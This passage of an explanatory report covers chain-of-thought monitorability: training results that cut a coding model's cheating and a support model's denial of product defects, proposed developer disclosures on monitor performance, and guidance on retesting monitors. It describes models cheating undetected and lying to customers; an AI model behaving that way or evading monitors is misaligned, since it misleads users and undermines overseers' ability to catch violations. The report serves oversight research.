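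In the coding experiment, most of the benefit came from the model cheating less. The share of answers that cheated fell from 86.3% to 26.6%, and undetected cheating fell from about 851 to 167 per 1,000 answers. If the model had kept cheating as often, the lower miss rate would have reduced undetected cheating only to about 540 per 1,000. The false alarm rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Without the penalty for drifting outputs, the miss rate fell further, to 45.5%, but the false alarm rate reached 20.1%.

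The customer-support model also behaved better. When a product had a defect, the model denied it in 24.5% of runs, down from 55.6% but still far above the 0.7% from before it read the invented documents.

The method also helped with a model whose traces nobody had deliberately degraded. Two monitors read part of each trace and predicted whether the response would be safe. On three benchmarks of harmful requests, the method raised their balanced accuracy by 3 to 11 percentage points.

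*Learning to Be Monitored* reports gains from three other training methods, one of which uses rewards based on a monitor's results. The gains varied with the method, the model and the monitor, and the paper's two scores sometimes led to different conclusions about the same task.

The gains are promising but don't yet offset the decline in leading models. Anwar and colleagues leave open whether the gains extend to failures that arise naturally in stronger agents, and whether the gains survive later training. They measured how well monitors did when reading traces, but not whether a better trace would help a monitor that already had the action log. A developer would have to train the agent and then repeat the British comparison to find out.

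### What developers could publish

People outside a company can follow these changes only if it publishes comparable results. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, by Jacob Davies and Theo Bearman, selects five disclosures from 21 candidates:

| Disclosure | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Access to full traces and details of the architecture | Whether qualified outsiders can check that the model still needs written reasoning |
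| Naturalness | How easily a person can follow the traces |
| Faithfulness | How well the traces match what influenced the model, on tests covering several kinds of failure |
| Detection | The share of harmful behaviour that the monitoring system misses |
| Uplift | How much better a monitor does with the trace than with the actions alone |

Access comes first because outsiders need the traces to check the other four results. Uplift was negative in the British test, which made this comparison.

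The paper's audit found that none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published all five, but each had been published by at least one frontier developer, so the full set is feasible. The paper leaves the choice of test to each developer, which allows for better methods and makes it harder to train a model to suit one fixed test. However, figures may not be comparable between companies, or between years at the same company. A developer could help by running its previous test on the new model alongside any new test, and by stating the false alarm rates and the exact versions of the agent and monitor.

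Some of this is already happening. OpenAI promised in March to report in its system cards how well its models can control their reasoning traces, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers publish the results of standard monitorability tests in their model cards. Under the EU's code of practice, developers file such reports with the AI Office, according to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026).

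Davies and Bearman hope that publication will make a decline harmful to a developer's reputation. They admit this may not be enough, since OpenAI disclosed Astra's lower monitorability, drew considerable criticism and released the model anyway.

### When to run a new test

A change to the agent, the monitor, the trace format or the task should trigger a new test, but not always a complete one.

| What changes | Why the old result may not hold | What to run again |
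|---|---|---|
| The agent, through a new model or further training | Its actions and traces may differ, and its clean records may score differently | New sessions with the new agent, under every input option |
| The monitor, through a new model or new instructions | It may score the same records differently | The stored records, with new thresholds |
| The trace format, such as a summary in place of the full text | Useful or misleading passages may disappear | The same sessions in the old and new formats |
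| The task, through new tools, longer sessions or different rules | The mix of violations and the evidence for them may differ | New violations and clean records from the new work |

A new agent is the most expensive change to test because the stored records cover only the old agent's behavior. Small updates also warrant a test, since METR's fine-tuning result suggests that even limited training can alter a trace. OpenAI checked for loss of monitorability after discovering that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several models during training, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

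A retest also has to be large enough to detect a change that matters. If a monitor missed 19 of 100 violations in the old test and 30 of 100 in the new one, the margin of error on the 11-point difference would be about 12 points, so chance could explain it. With 400 violations in each test, the margin would be about 6 points.

Developers should bring the next test forward after a sharp rise in either tracked property, like the one from 6 minutes to 40, rather than wait for a problem to show up in the monitor's ordinary output. A drop in flags could mean that the monitor is missing more violations or that the agent is behaving better.
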